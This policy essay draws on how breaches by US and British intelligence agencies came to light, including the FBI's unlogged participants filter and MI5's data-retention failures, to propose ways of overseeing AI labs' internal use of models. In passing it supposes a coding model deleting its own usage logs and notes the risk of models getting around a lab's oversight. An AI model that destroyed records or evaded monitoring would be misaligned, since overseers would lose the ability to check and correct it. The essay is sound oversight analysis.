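# Detecting noncompliance inside secretive organizations as a model for overseeing AI labs

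## What overseers of intelligence agencies and AI labs have to check

The overseers of intelligence agencies are the courts, inspectors and commissioners with a legal duty to check whether spy agencies obey the laws limiting what they may collect and read. The United States and Britain have had such overseers for decades, and in that time agencies have repeatedly told their overseers they were complying when they were not. Legislators have recently begun to put comparable duties on AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The overseers of labs are new and have almost no record of their own to learn from, but they can study how each breach by an intelligence agency came to light, which is evidence about which methods of checking work.

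Intelligence agencies and AI labs hold nearly all the evidence about their own conduct, and secrecy prevents outsiders from doing some of the checking they otherwise would. A car buyer notices when the brakes fail, and a rival manufacturer can take the same car apart. But someone whose emails an FBI analyst has read will usually never hear of it, and no reporter can ask for the search log. Even the current rules can be secret. The court order that now governs one of the largest American surveillance programmes dates from March 2026. Two senators asked in April for its release within 15 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), but it was still unpublished in early December. Labs keep secrets for commercial and security reasons, and the law protects some of that secrecy. The reports that labs file on their internal use of AI are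 exempt from public-records requests in both California and New York.

An overseer starts from an assurance, a statement by the organization to its overseer or the public that it complies with a rule. The overseer then has to find out whether the assurance is true, using evidence that the organization mostly controls.

### Section 702 and its overseers

Much of the American record comes from Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008. It lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from US phone, email and cloud companies without a warrant for each person.

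Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification, with procedures for choosing targets and for handling and searching the communications collected. They send it to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which either orders corrections or approves it for up to a year. After approval, agency staff choose targets day to day and direct companies to hand over the targets' communications. Targets must be foreigners reasonably believed to be outside the United States, but the collection also includes their messages with people in the United States. Analysts can then search the stored communications. A search using a term that identifies an American or US resident is called a U.S. person query.

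US intelligence officials estimated that the Section 702 programme had 349,823 targets in 2025, and the FBI counted 7,413 searches for Americans' data that year, down from 119,383 in 2022, according to the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Judges do not approve individual targets, and the FBI approves its own searches. So the court can approve sound procedures and still not know whether anyone follows them. Many of the known compliance incidents (single events in which an organization broke a rule that binds it, intentionally or not) arose in daily decisions made under procedures the court had approved for the year.

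The statute expired on 12 June 2026, along with the rest of FISA's Title VII. Collection continues because transition rules keep existing court orders in force until they run out, and the FISC had approved a one-year certification in March. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the end date as 17 March 2027. Until then, the Congressional Research Service explains, companies must still comply with the government's directives and the court keeps its authority over them. An agency that broke the procedures today would therefore be in breach, just as it would have been before the lapse. After that date, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

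Congress had not renewed the law by 4 December 2026. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew it before the new Congress sits, and *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan to attach an extension to the annual defence bill. Senator Ron Wyden and privacy groups oppose renewal without major reforms, and have long sought a warrant requirement for searching Americans' data. As of 18 November, the date of the last firm report, negotiators had not decided whether to include the extension in the bill.

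Several bodies share the checking. The FISC is a panel of federal judges who usually hear only the government's side, so they rely largely on its account of the facts. The Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD) argues the agencies' case in that court. Its lawyers also review the agencies' targeting and searches, and report compliance incidents to the judges. The department's Inspector General is separate from the NSD and can audit or investigate any part of the department, including the FBI, but can only recommend changes. The FBI created its Office of Internal Auditing in 2020, on the Attorney General's instruction, to audit the Bureau's use of surveillance powers. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small independent agency, reviews counterterrorism programmes and publishes nonbinding recommendations.

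Britain divides the work differently. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge whose office is known as IPCO, leads judges who approve warrants and inspectors who visit the agencies and examine their records. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints from people who believe a public body has spied on them unlawfully. It can quash warrants, order records destroyed and award compensation.

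Overseers have difficulty combining access with independence. An auditor inside the FBI can easily get the search records but works for the FBI's director. The British tribunal is independent of the agencies, but it takes up a case only when somebody is suspicious enough to complain.

### What labs promise, and why internal deployment is hard to see

A lab makes most of its assurances in its safety framework and in the reports it issues with new models. The safety framework is a published document that sets out which risks the lab tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. The assurances cover which dangerous capabilities the lab tested for and what it found, how it monitors what its models do, and how it protects model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) against theft. They also cover internal deployment, which is a lab's use of an AI model inside the company, often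 before or without public release. Typically, such a model writes code in the lab's own systems or runs experiments for its researchers.

Once a lab releases a model, outsiders can gather evidence about it. If the lab has promised that the model refuses requests for help with a nerve agent, anyone with an account can test that promise. Outsiders have no such access to a model deployed only inside the lab. Only the lab's own logs, if it kept them, would show when it first ran the model, how many staff used it, which systems it could change and whether anybody was watching. Security and monitoring are nearly as hard to check. Outsiders may learn from a theft that a lab's security has failed, but they have no comparable way to learn that it works.

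Overseers also have to ask about internal use separately from deployment, because California's and New York's laws do not count it as deployment. Both laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, excluding access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. They cover "internal use" in separate provisions. A lab could therefore truthfully write that it has not deployed a model that its whole engineering staff uses every day.

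### The laws that bind labs

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 (DWT, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025). It applies to "frontier developers", defined as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A lab can therefore come under the law before it has released anything. The heavier duties, including the safety framework, apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A lab that trains at this scale on investors' money but sells little has only the lighter duties. The definitions may change, since California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that,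 whether to update them.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the Act's whole text, so summaries from the previous winter can be out of date. The amended Act uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State", and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

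Both laws require labs to file incident notices after a breach or dangerous event, and both carry civil penalties. California's also protects whistleblowers.

The bodies that oversee AI labs are still taking shape. In California, labs report to the Office of Emergency Services, and in September 2026 the governor ordered officials to speed up a system for independent safety audits of AI models, as reported in StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services handles registration and incident reports, while a unit that the Attorney General announced on 17 November will bring the cases. At the time, that unit was still hiring and the registration portal had been open for a week, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Like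 a licence, a current disclosure statement is required before a large developer may develop or operate a frontier model in New York, but the items the bill lists for that statement are the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, none of which concerns safety. The FISC, by contrast, can refuse a certification until the government fixes it.

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records.

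The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it meets its binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Those duties began for makers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from 2 August 2026. The code's safety and security chapter concerns only models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, so whether they cover a model that a lab keeps to itself is less certain than it is under the state laws.

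The main threat to the American rules is federal pre-emption, a national law that overrides those of the states, which has not happened yet. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. StateScoop overstates the order by calling it a ban on enforcing those laws, since a president cannot repeal a state statute by order. Congress could override state laws, and a bipartisan House draft would do so for AI for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft from Senate negotiators would also override state laws, while giving the federal government power to stop unsafe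 releases. The Great American AI Act, the pre-emption proposal that a coalition of state lawmakers had opposed in June, was still a discussion draft in mid-November. Anyone planning to rely on SB 53 or the RAISE Act should first check for a federal bill.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

An overseer with a duty to check still has to decide where to look. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two approaches. In "police patrol" oversight, the overseer examines a sample of the organization's activity on its own initiative to find and deter violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, the overseer sets up rules and procedures that let other people spot violations and complain, and intervenes when they do.

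McCubbins and Schwartz answered the charge that Congress neglected its duty to supervise federal agencies. They argued that Congress had sensibly chosen alarms over patrols. A patrol spends most of its time on conduct that turns out to be fine, and it misses violations that matter to voters because it can look at only a sample. With alarms, the injured parties search for violations at their own expense, and legislators spend their time on problems that somebody cares about.

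The case for relying on alarms depends on injured people noticing the injury. A farmer knows when he loses a subsidy, but an American doesn't know when an analyst types their name into a database. Members of the public also don't know when a lab exposes them to some risk by running an unreleased model without monitoring. Almost everyone in a position to notice a problem inside a secretive organization works there. This weakens the case for alarms but doesn't destroy it, because employees do report problems, and sometimes the organizations themselves do too.

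Most of the methods that have exposed breaches at intelligence agencies are either fire alarms, which alert the overseer to a problem, or patrols, in which the overseer looks for one. Reports from insiders and complaints to the British tribunal are fire alarms. Incident notices and other self-reports are too, but they depend on the organization that may have committed the breach to report it. Inspections are patrols, as are technical audits, which examine systems, logs and records instead of relying on policies and interviews alone. Outside evidence, such as a leaked document or a court filing, can be either, depending on whether the overseer was given it or went looking for it.

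Patrols, such as random inspections, cost more than alarms, such as incident notices, and they require a right of entry that overseers of AI labs mostly do not yet have. But overseers can use patrols to measure how well the alarms work. If inspectors open 200 records at random and find ten breaches, only one of which the organization had reported, they have found nine failures to report that incident notices would not have revealed.

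## Stating the rule so that a breach can be recognised

Inspectors who open 200 records need to know in advance what would count as a breach, and whether the records cover all the conduct that the rule governs. An assurance seldom tells them either. Nobody can check the sentence "we comply with our querying procedures" until someone has broken it into four parts:

1. the rule, in its exact words and with the date of the version in force;
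2. the unit, meaning the single act or object that can break the rule;
3. the full set of those units over a stated period, wherever they occurred;
4. the record that captures each unit in enough detail to judge it.

All four are easy to state for a speed limit. The rule is 30 miles an hour, the unit is one car passing, the full set is every car on every road with that limit, and the record is the camera footage. A police force with cameras only on the main road can truthfully report that 99 per cent of the cars it filmed kept to the limit, yet know nothing about the side streets. The side streets are a coverage gap, meaning activity that the rule applies to but the audited records do not capture. The FBI had such a gap in the database where its staff run most of their Section 702 searches.

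### The FBI's query standard

Under the FBI's procedures, a search of raw Section 702 data must, with narrow exceptions, be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the 18 March ruling that approved that year's procedures, lists three conditions, which officials call purpose, justification and design. The person searching must aim to retrieve foreign intelligence and have a specific factual basis for expecting to find some. The search must also be reasonably tailored to avoid retrieving other material unnecessarily.

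A search can fail any one of these conditions while meeting the others. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), which covers the year from April 2024, gives examples of each. One FBI employee ran 43 searches to retrieve junk mail, which failed the purpose condition. Other employees mistyped a search term, which failed the justification condition because they had facts about the person they meant to look up but none about whoever uses the address they typed. A few failed the design condition because they ran searches without the limits, such as a date range or a case file, that a lawyer had approved.

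Whether a search breaks the rule also depends on when it was run. On 17 September 2024 the court approved new procedures that exempt searches meant only to find and label junk mail, so such a search could have been a breach that August and lawful that October.

The FBI must also follow set procedures for U.S. person queries. It must record the search term, the searcher must write down the factual basis beforehand, and a lawyer or supervisor must approve the search unless it could help avert a threat to life. About half of the noncompliant U.S. person queries that the DOJ Office of the Inspector General counted met the query standard but broke these procedures. An overseer who hears that a search "was compliant" should ask whether the speaker means the query standard or the procedures.

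The number of queries, and so of breaches, depends on the counting method. FBI staff can run a "batch job", a single action that searches for many terms at once on one justification. In one episode they used batch jobs to search for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. That amounts to a few mistakes if each batch job counts as one, but more than 19,000 if each search term does. The annual public count of U.S. person queries leaves out repeated searches for the same term, while the Inspector General's count of reviewed queries may include them.

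The full set is harder still, because FBI staff decide what goes into it. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which renewed Section 702 in April 2024, required the Justice Department to audit every U.S. person query within 180 days. In practice, the audit covered only queries that users had labelled as U.S. person queries. In 2021 the NSD had found more than 60,000 mislabelled queries, and over 90 per cent of that year's labelling errors marked an American's identifier as a foreigner's. An auditor who read every query labelled as a U.S. person query would have missed all of those. Labelling has improved a good deal since, but this kind of audit still can't measure how many U.S. person queries are mislabelled.

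### Disagreement over what the standard meant

The NSD's reviews of FBI searches found no significant problems in the first several years of Section 702, but found many from about 2016. FBI staff were running lists of names through the data to see whether anything derogatory came back, and giving one reason for the whole list. The NSD held that the standard required staff to assess each name.

In October 2018 the court found that the FBI's procedures, as its staff applied them, violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. One cause it named was a "lack of a common understanding within FBI and NSD" of when a search was reasonably likely to succeed. The FBI also kept no written reasons for its searches of Americans' data, unlike the other three agencies with access to the raw data. That made the disagreement hard to detect, because a reviewer who sees only the search term has to guess why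 someone ran the search.

The FBI began requiring written reasons in 2019, but it let users choose one from a drop-down menu. In September 2021 the court doubted that a menu choice amounted to a statement of facts. It also found that the FBI and the NSD still understood the standard differently, and called the FBI's reading "unreasonably lenient". By then the government had reported that in three months the FBI had run no searches of Americans' data solely for evidence of a crime, a claim that the court said "strains credulity".

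That autumn the FBI replaced the menu with a box in which users had to type their own explanation. In November the government issued guidance with examples of proper and improper searches, and in 2022 it rewrote the procedures to state the standard more clearly. The NSD's later reviews found that staff understood it better. Many other changes came in at the same time, so nobody can say how much the examples helped, but asking for them takes an overseer little effort. Ten worked examples, some proper and some improper, would have exposed the disagreement years earlier than counting violations did. Until the FBI and the NSD agreed on the standard, an FBI official could sincerely report compliance with a rule that the court thought the Bureau was breaking.

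The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court dealt with two more disputes of this kind in its March 2025 ruling. One concerned an NSA system that lets analysts search Section 702 data using identifiers the agency had selected under Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that governs much American spying outside FISA. The government conceded that the order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does, but argued that internal policies narrow the NSA's practice to match FISA's definition, so no violations had occurred. The judge did not think the information provided fully supported that conclusion. He told the government to explain how the policies ensured that the searches met all three conditions, and whether Americans' identifiers could be among the search terms.

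Under FISA, information about a foreigner counts as foreign intelligence if it "relates to" a threat such as terrorism, but information about an American counts only if it is "necessary" for protecting against the threat. The agencies' procedures included this stricter test by referring to the statute, but did not state the test or explain how to apply it. In February 2025 the FISA court rejected such procedures for a new programme to collect intelligence on drug trafficking, where many of the messages collected would concern ordinary people. A month later it accepted similar wording for the three existing programmes, because their narrower choice of targets made mistakes less likely. How precisely an overseer needs to define a rule depends partly on how often staff will face doubtful cases.

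### The participants filter

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General calls the FBI's main database for Section 702 searches System 1. Staff described it as "ancient" and "brittle". Its advanced filter lets a user pick a case file, or a phone number or email address under surveillance, and review the associated communications. The filter also lists the "participants", the people in contact with the target, and the user can select one to read that person's communications. Some versions of the list show how often each participant appears.

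Selecting a participant probably felt to a user like sorting results that were already on the screen, and the FBI had configured System 1 to treat it that way. The software did not register the selection as a query, so it did not prompt the user to seek a lawyer's approval or enter a reason, and it kept no record of each use.

NSD lawyers cannot access System 1 themselves. They sometimes watch FBI staff use it during field office reviews and training sessions, and over the years they have spotted several functions that lead to violations. Around August 2024 they became aware of the participants filter. They promptly told the court about it and said they were still working out whether it broke the rules. In its 17 September ruling, the court ordered the government to report whether the filter ran queries and, if so, whether those queries had met the requirements.

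The NSD's lawyers watched the filter in use and consulted the FBI's technical and legal staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. They gave the court an interim update in December and their conclusion in a notice dated 7 February 2025. They wrote that selecting a participant ran a new query on the raw data, with the participant's account as the search term, rather than just sorting earlier results. FISA defines a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve the contents of collected communications, or data about them. That definition covers terms the user clicks on as well as terms the user types.

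The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025, at the NSD's direction, and committed to notifying the court if it decided to turn the filter back on. Its engineers then changed System 1 so that each use of the filter registers as a query and brings up the standard prompts. Later that year the NSD judged the new version compliant, the FBI reactivated it, and the NSD informed the court at around the same time.

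This happened while the FBI was under closer scrutiny than ever. Since April 2024, NSD lawyers had been reviewing every labelled U.S. person query, starting on each week's batch the following week. However carefully they read that log, they could not have discovered the filter from it, because using the filter left no entry. Finding it required someone to learn what the software did. To find this kind of gap, an overseer should ask staff to demonstrate every way of accessing the data, then check whether each demonstration left an entry in the log.

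### What anyone can still know about 2024

The NSD could not test the old filter searches because the records it needed did not exist. Its lawyers still thought that if the original search was compliant, "most, but not necessarily all" of the filter searches probably met the query standard. They reasoned that a filter search covers only part of what the original search covered.

That argument supports the design condition well but justification less well. A foreign agent's messages, taken together, may well contain foreign intelligence even if his messages to a cousin in Ohio contain none, so a fact that justifies searching all his messages does not necessarily justify singling out those to the cousin. The argument does not help with the procedural rules. The NSD accepted that the filter had probably produced U.S. person queries, and that these probably broke the requirements for approval,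 written reasons and record-keeping. It found no sign that anyone had used the filter on politicians or journalists, or purely to look for evidence of a crime, but this is weak reassurance because there was no log.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that favours a warrant requirement, calls the episode evasion in its briefing *FISA Section 702* (2026). It argues that the true number of U.S. person queries in 2024 is "unknown and likely unknowable", and that nobody can take the reported rise in compliance at face value because no one audited the filter searches.

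The critics are right about the numbers. The published count, 5,518 U.S. person queries in the year to November 2024, is a minimum, and the 98.6 per cent compliance rate that the Inspector General calculated from the NSD's reviews covers only the labelled searches. The long decline in searches is still probably real. The steepest part came after 2021, when the FBI stopped including Section 702 data in searches by default and began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches. Both changes would have reduced the number however people used the filter. But some staff may have come to prefer the filter because it involved no paperwork, and nobody can now rule that out. As for "evasion", neither the court's ruling nor the Inspector General's report finds that anyone built or used the filter to get round the rules.

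The March 2025 ruling also describes a far bigger breach, whose extent the FBI could measure better. A coding error in a November 2020 software update stopped an FBI system from deleting certain emails and chats on schedule, and the Bureau wrongly kept 72,391,011 items. It could tell the court that its staff had opened 130,514 of them after the deletion date and had passed information on 193 times. For the participants filter, the FBI could not give even a rough number. A third, smaller problem was an automatic alert that wrongly marked some messages as empty, which may have caused the FBI to keep data too long. The Bureau can't establish how much data was affected, because it can't tell which markings the alert made. The court thought the privacy harm from the alert was probably small, and it approved the year's procedures despite all three problems.

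### The ruling of March 2026

Filtering came back before the court a year later, and the court issued the unpublished order under which collection now continues. The order is dated 17 March 2026, according to the two senators' letter asking for its release, which appears in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office. EPIC, a privacy group, sued for the order on 24 November. Everything known about its content comes from journalists' unnamed sources and from unclassified talking points that the administration sent to Congress.

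The judge raised concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse*. The New York Times had reported the judge's reasoning that a search on a foreign target becomes a U.S. person query when an analyst narrows the results to one American's communications, so the agencies would have to re-engineer the tools. The American Prospect (2026) repeats the Times's account of the re-engineering, but Nextgov/FCW had not confirmed the Times's details itself. The talking points are milder, and state only that the proposed approach "could present deficiencies". According to them, the government had until 16 April to fix the problem or appeal. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026) reported that the Justice Department had chosen to appeal.

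Some news coverage confused this ruling with a different classified opinion that Senator Wyden had been warning about, which concerned a secret interpretation of the law. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) distinguishes the two. Anyone citing the March ruling should check which one their source means.

The Brennan Center, relying on press reports, says the FBI's tool in the 2026 case was similar to the participants filter but separate from it, and that the Justice Department seems to have approved its use. If that is right, government lawyers who had called one filter a query in 2025 then allowed another that the court considered much the same. The FBI's 2025 count of searches for Americans' data would also be too low, for the same reason as its 2024 count. Demand Progress, a campaign group, objected that the administration was asking Congress to renew the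 law despite a known, unresolved problem.

### Deployment, use, new models and safeguards at a lab

A lab can end up in the same position as the FBI without anyone intending to deceive, because the terms in its assurances are at least as loosely defined as "query". "Deployed" is the easiest to define, since the state laws already define it to exclude internal use.

"Use" is harder to define. Suppose an engineer gives a coding model one instruction and it starts 40 copies of itself, which work through the night. That could count as one use or 41, just as a batch job could count as one search or 19,000. Some uses have no person at the keyboard, as when one model grades the training data for another. And if a lab logs what its staff do through an internal chat page or coding tool, a researcher who loads the model's weights directly on the computing cluster may not appear in that log. That gap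 would be the lab's version of the participants filter, and outsiders can't know which labs have one.

The term "new model" is also imprecise. Training produces a series of saved versions, and developers go on adjusting a model after the main run ends. They may also keep a version without the usual refusals for research. If the safety team tested the March version and the engineers are using the May version, the lab's statement that it tested "the model" may be false of the version in use. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The developer's safety framework must describe how it decides which modifications are substantial, so the developer itself defines when a modified model requires a report. A model used only internally requires no such report, however much the lab modifies it, because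 the requirement applies only at deployment.

To call a safeguard "in force", a lab should have to state what share of use it covers, who acts on the results, and who can switch it off. Without those details, "we monitor internal use" might mean that software scans every session and a person reads each alert within the hour, or that it scans a tenth of sessions and sends alerts to a mailbox that nobody opens.

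### What labs must disclose about internal use

SB 53 addresses internal use directly. A large developer's framework must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and reports to the office.

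This gives little to an overseer looking for the four parts. The office receives a summary of an assessment, which is two steps away from any log. The Act does not require a list of the models in internal use, the number of people or automated processes using them, or the records behind the assessment. It forbids a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A lab with its own honest reading of "use" could well fall within that exemption, as the FBI might have with its reading of "query". If the lab and the overseer agree on a written definition beforehand, the lab will find it much harder to argue later that a different reading was reasonable.

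*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, goes further. It recommends that labs extend their safety frameworks to internal deployment, set policies on who may use internal systems and for what, and share information about those systems with selected outsiders, including governments. Such a usage policy would help an overseer start a list of all users, though it would cover only the authorised ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, identifies three weaknesses in the American and European rules: unclear scope, assessments made at a single moment while internal systems keep changing, and regulators' lack of information. The second is the problem of the March and May versions, since a lab that reports every quarter may describe a model that its engineers stopped using weeks ago.

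### Rewriting a vague sentence

SB 53 also requires a framework to describe how the lab reviews its safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". A lab could meet that requirement with a sentence like this one, composed here from the Act's own wording:

> We review the adequacy of our mitigations before using a frontier model extensively internally.

No log could prove it false, since the lab can always reply that the use was not yet extensive. A version that an overseer could test would read more like this:

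> From 1 January to 31 March 2027, no person outside the evaluation team and no automated process ran any saved version of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations before the head of safety had signed a review of that version's mitigations. A run is one job or session that loads the model's weights. The cluster's job and weight-access logs list every run, and the review register holds every signed review.

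The longer text replaces "extensively" with a trigger that either happened or did not. It requires a review of each saved version, so a review signed in March does not cover a version saved in May. It also covers automated processes, and it relies on the cluster's logs because the chat page's logs would not show a direct load of the weights. An overseer can pick runs at random and check whether each has a signed review dated before the run. To test the logs, the overseer can ask an engineer to run the model by every available route and check whether each run appears in them.

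A lab could fairly object that requiring a signature for every saved version could stop researchers from trying small changes, and that some labs save versions many times a day. The two sides could agree to require a signature only for some versions, for example those that more than 50 people can use or that have run for more than 1,000 hours. But the lab would then have to count and record the people and hours for every version. The rewritten claim also sets no standard for the review, so a head of safety could comply by signing a single line. The rule should therefore list what a review must contain, starting with the tests the team ran, their results, and the version tested.

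## Requiring notice of breaches by a deadline

Once a lab and its overseer agree on what would break a rule, the overseer can require the lab to report each breach. An incident notice is a self-report that the law requires, with a set trigger, deadline and recipient. It takes the overseer little work and can reveal breaches that no inspector would have thought to look for. But somebody in the organization has to notice the breach, accept that it is one and send the report. Staff at MI5 and the NSA had evidence of breaches long before their overseers did.

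### The parts of a notice duty

Suppose a lab promises to keep its logs of internal use for a year. On 1 March a coding model deletes some of them. An engineer notices on 10 March, and on 1 April the security team confirms that the logs cannot be recovered. If the law allows 15 days, the notice is due on 16 March counting from the deletion, 25 March counting from its discovery, and 16 April counting from confirmation. Counting from the deletion means the deadline can pass before anyone knows about it, while counting from confirmation gives the lab a reason to investigate slowly. Discovery is the usual compromise, but the law then has to specify whose discovery counts, the engineer's or the legal department's.

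What triggers the duty to report matters more than the deadline. The lab must report the deleted logs if the trigger is a broken rule, but not if the trigger is harm and nobody gets hurt. A harm trigger spares the overseer many trivial reports, but it also hides the near misses that would show a safeguard failing.

The notice should go to someone with the power to act on it. It should say when the breach happened, when it was first suspected and when it was confirmed, so that the recipient can see how long each step took. First reports are usually incomplete, so the duty to report should include updates. The penalty for not reporting has to be worse than the consequences of reporting, or managers will have a reason to keep quiet.

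### The American and British duties

Rule 13 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's rules of procedure requires the government to tell the judge immediately, in writing, when it discovers either of two problems. Rule 13(a) applies when the government misstated or left out a material fact in something it gave the court, and it must also correct the error. Rule 13(b) applies when the government used a court-approved power in a way that broke the court's terms or the law. In both cases, it must explain the circumstances, any changes it will make, and what it proposes to do with the information it obtained.

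If the NSA tells the court that its software blocks a certain kind of search, and an engineer then finds that it doesn't, Rule 13(a) requires the NSA to correct its statement even if no analyst has ever run such a search. Labs have no such duty under SB 53. The Act bans materially false statements, but it does not expressly require a lab to correct a statement that was honest when made and later proved wrong.

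The court's rule requires notice of a breach "immediately" and sets no fine. Instead, the judge can refuse or restrict the next approval. The duty worked well in 2024, when government lawyers reported the FBI's participants filter while they were still deciding whether it broke the rules.

British agencies must report every "relevant error" to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. A relevant error is a failure to comply with a requirement that the Commissioner's judges review, and it must be of a kind described in a code of practice. The 2018 code on interception, quoted in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's judgment in *(1) Liberty, (2) Privacy International* (2023), gives the example of keeping material that the agency no longer needs. The agency must report the error as soon as reasonably practicable, and within ten working days after "appropriate internal governance processes" have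 established it. If the agency lacks the full facts by then, it sends an initial notice with a timetable for providing the rest. It must also tell the Commissioner when it first suspected the error.

A separate test determines whether the person affected is told. Under section 231 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Commissioner must inform them only if the error is "serious" and telling them is in the public interest. An error is serious only if it caused the person significant prejudice or harm, and a breach of their human rights is not enough by itself. The Commissioner made eight findings of serious error in 2018, according to IPCO, and told the people concerned that they could apply to the tribunal. In 2019 there were 14 such findings, from 18 investigations.

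The Bingham Centre's *serious mistakes in exercising investigatory powers* explains that British overseers have also used "serious error" in another sense. This one includes errors that wrongly disclose a large volume of communications data, whether or not anyone can identify a person who was harmed. The difference matters when reading the annual figures, because an agency could unlawfully keep millions of files without committing a "serious error" in the section 231 sense if no particular person was harmed.

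### MI5's red risk

MI5, Britain's domestic security service, stored and analysed data it had collected under warrants in a computer system that the tribunal calls the TE, for "technology environment". The law required MI5 to delete this data when it no longer had grounds to keep it, but parts of the TE had no effective process for doing so. Two campaign groups, Liberty and Privacy International, took MI5 and the Home Secretary to the tribunal, whose judges used internal papers to work out who had known what.

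The first clear record is a minute from 18 November 2014 stating that MI5 was keeping a vast amount of data it did not need. The stated worry was that MI5 might fail to find documents it had to disclose in court cases. Eight days later the Interception Commissioner inspected MI5, received a briefing on deletion, and concluded that MI5 had a good level of compliance. The tribunal accepted that MI5 had answered the Commissioner's earlier questions properly, but found that serious failings existed from late 2014 and that the Management Board should have dealt with them urgently.

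In January 2016 an MI5 compliance team found that data might be held in "ungoverned spaces", against policy. MI5's witness later accepted that by May the agency knew there was a very high risk it was breaking the law. An undated paper compared much of the system to the "wild west". In March 2017 staff wrote a paper seeking formal accreditation for the TE, in which they also conceded that MI5 could not assure outsiders it was handling information lawfully.

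The Home Office, the ministry responsible for MI5, was also warned. From December 2016, MI5's quarterly reports listed a "red" risk that it was not complying with the law on handling information. Officials arranged a meeting about it in February 2017, but nobody took minutes, and Henry Hirsch, the official in charge of overseeing MI5, could not attend. Officials planned to send ministers specific advice, but dropped the plan after the Westminster Bridge attack that March. Hirsch never asked which legal obligations were at stake, and he told the tribunal that he had understood the entry to mean MI5 might fail to comply in future, not that it was already failing.

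That reading was possible because MI5 recorded the problem as a risk. Managers can accept a risk, reduce it, or move it from red to amber, but they cannot do any of that with a breach that has already happened. The tribunal cited a 2020 ruling in which Justice Gleeson found the same habit at Canada's intelligence service. Officials there had labelled plainly illegal activity a "high legal risk", weighed it against the benefits, and gone ahead.

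The pressure to report grew in 2018, as Britain's new surveillance law came into force. In May and July MI5 assured the Home Office in writing that it would be ready to operate in full compliance. In June the Home Office recorded in its minutes that MI5 would brief the Investigatory Powers Commissioner on the risks. On 4 October an internal committee paper still rated some legal compliance risks red, and that month MI5's Executive Board learned that the agency's systems "are not handling data in accordance with our legal obligations". Yet on 18 October MI5 told the Home Office that the risk had moved to amber and that it therefore no longer needed to brief the Commissioner. According to a board paper of 30 October, MI5 faced the risk that the Commissioner might refuse to approve new warrants. On 28 November MI5's deputy director general told the Home Office that the Home Secretary did not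 need a briefing either.

In December MI5's information policy director recommended reporting the problem as soon as possible, and warned that if the Commissioner found out some other way, he would consider it a significant breach of trust. A board committee agreed on 24 January 2019. A week later the deputy director general wrote to the Commissioner that putting the new law into practice had "gone well so far", and did not report the problem. MI5 finally briefed him on 27 February. He sent inspectors within three weeks, and on 5 April ruled that MI5 had undoubtedly held data unlawfully.

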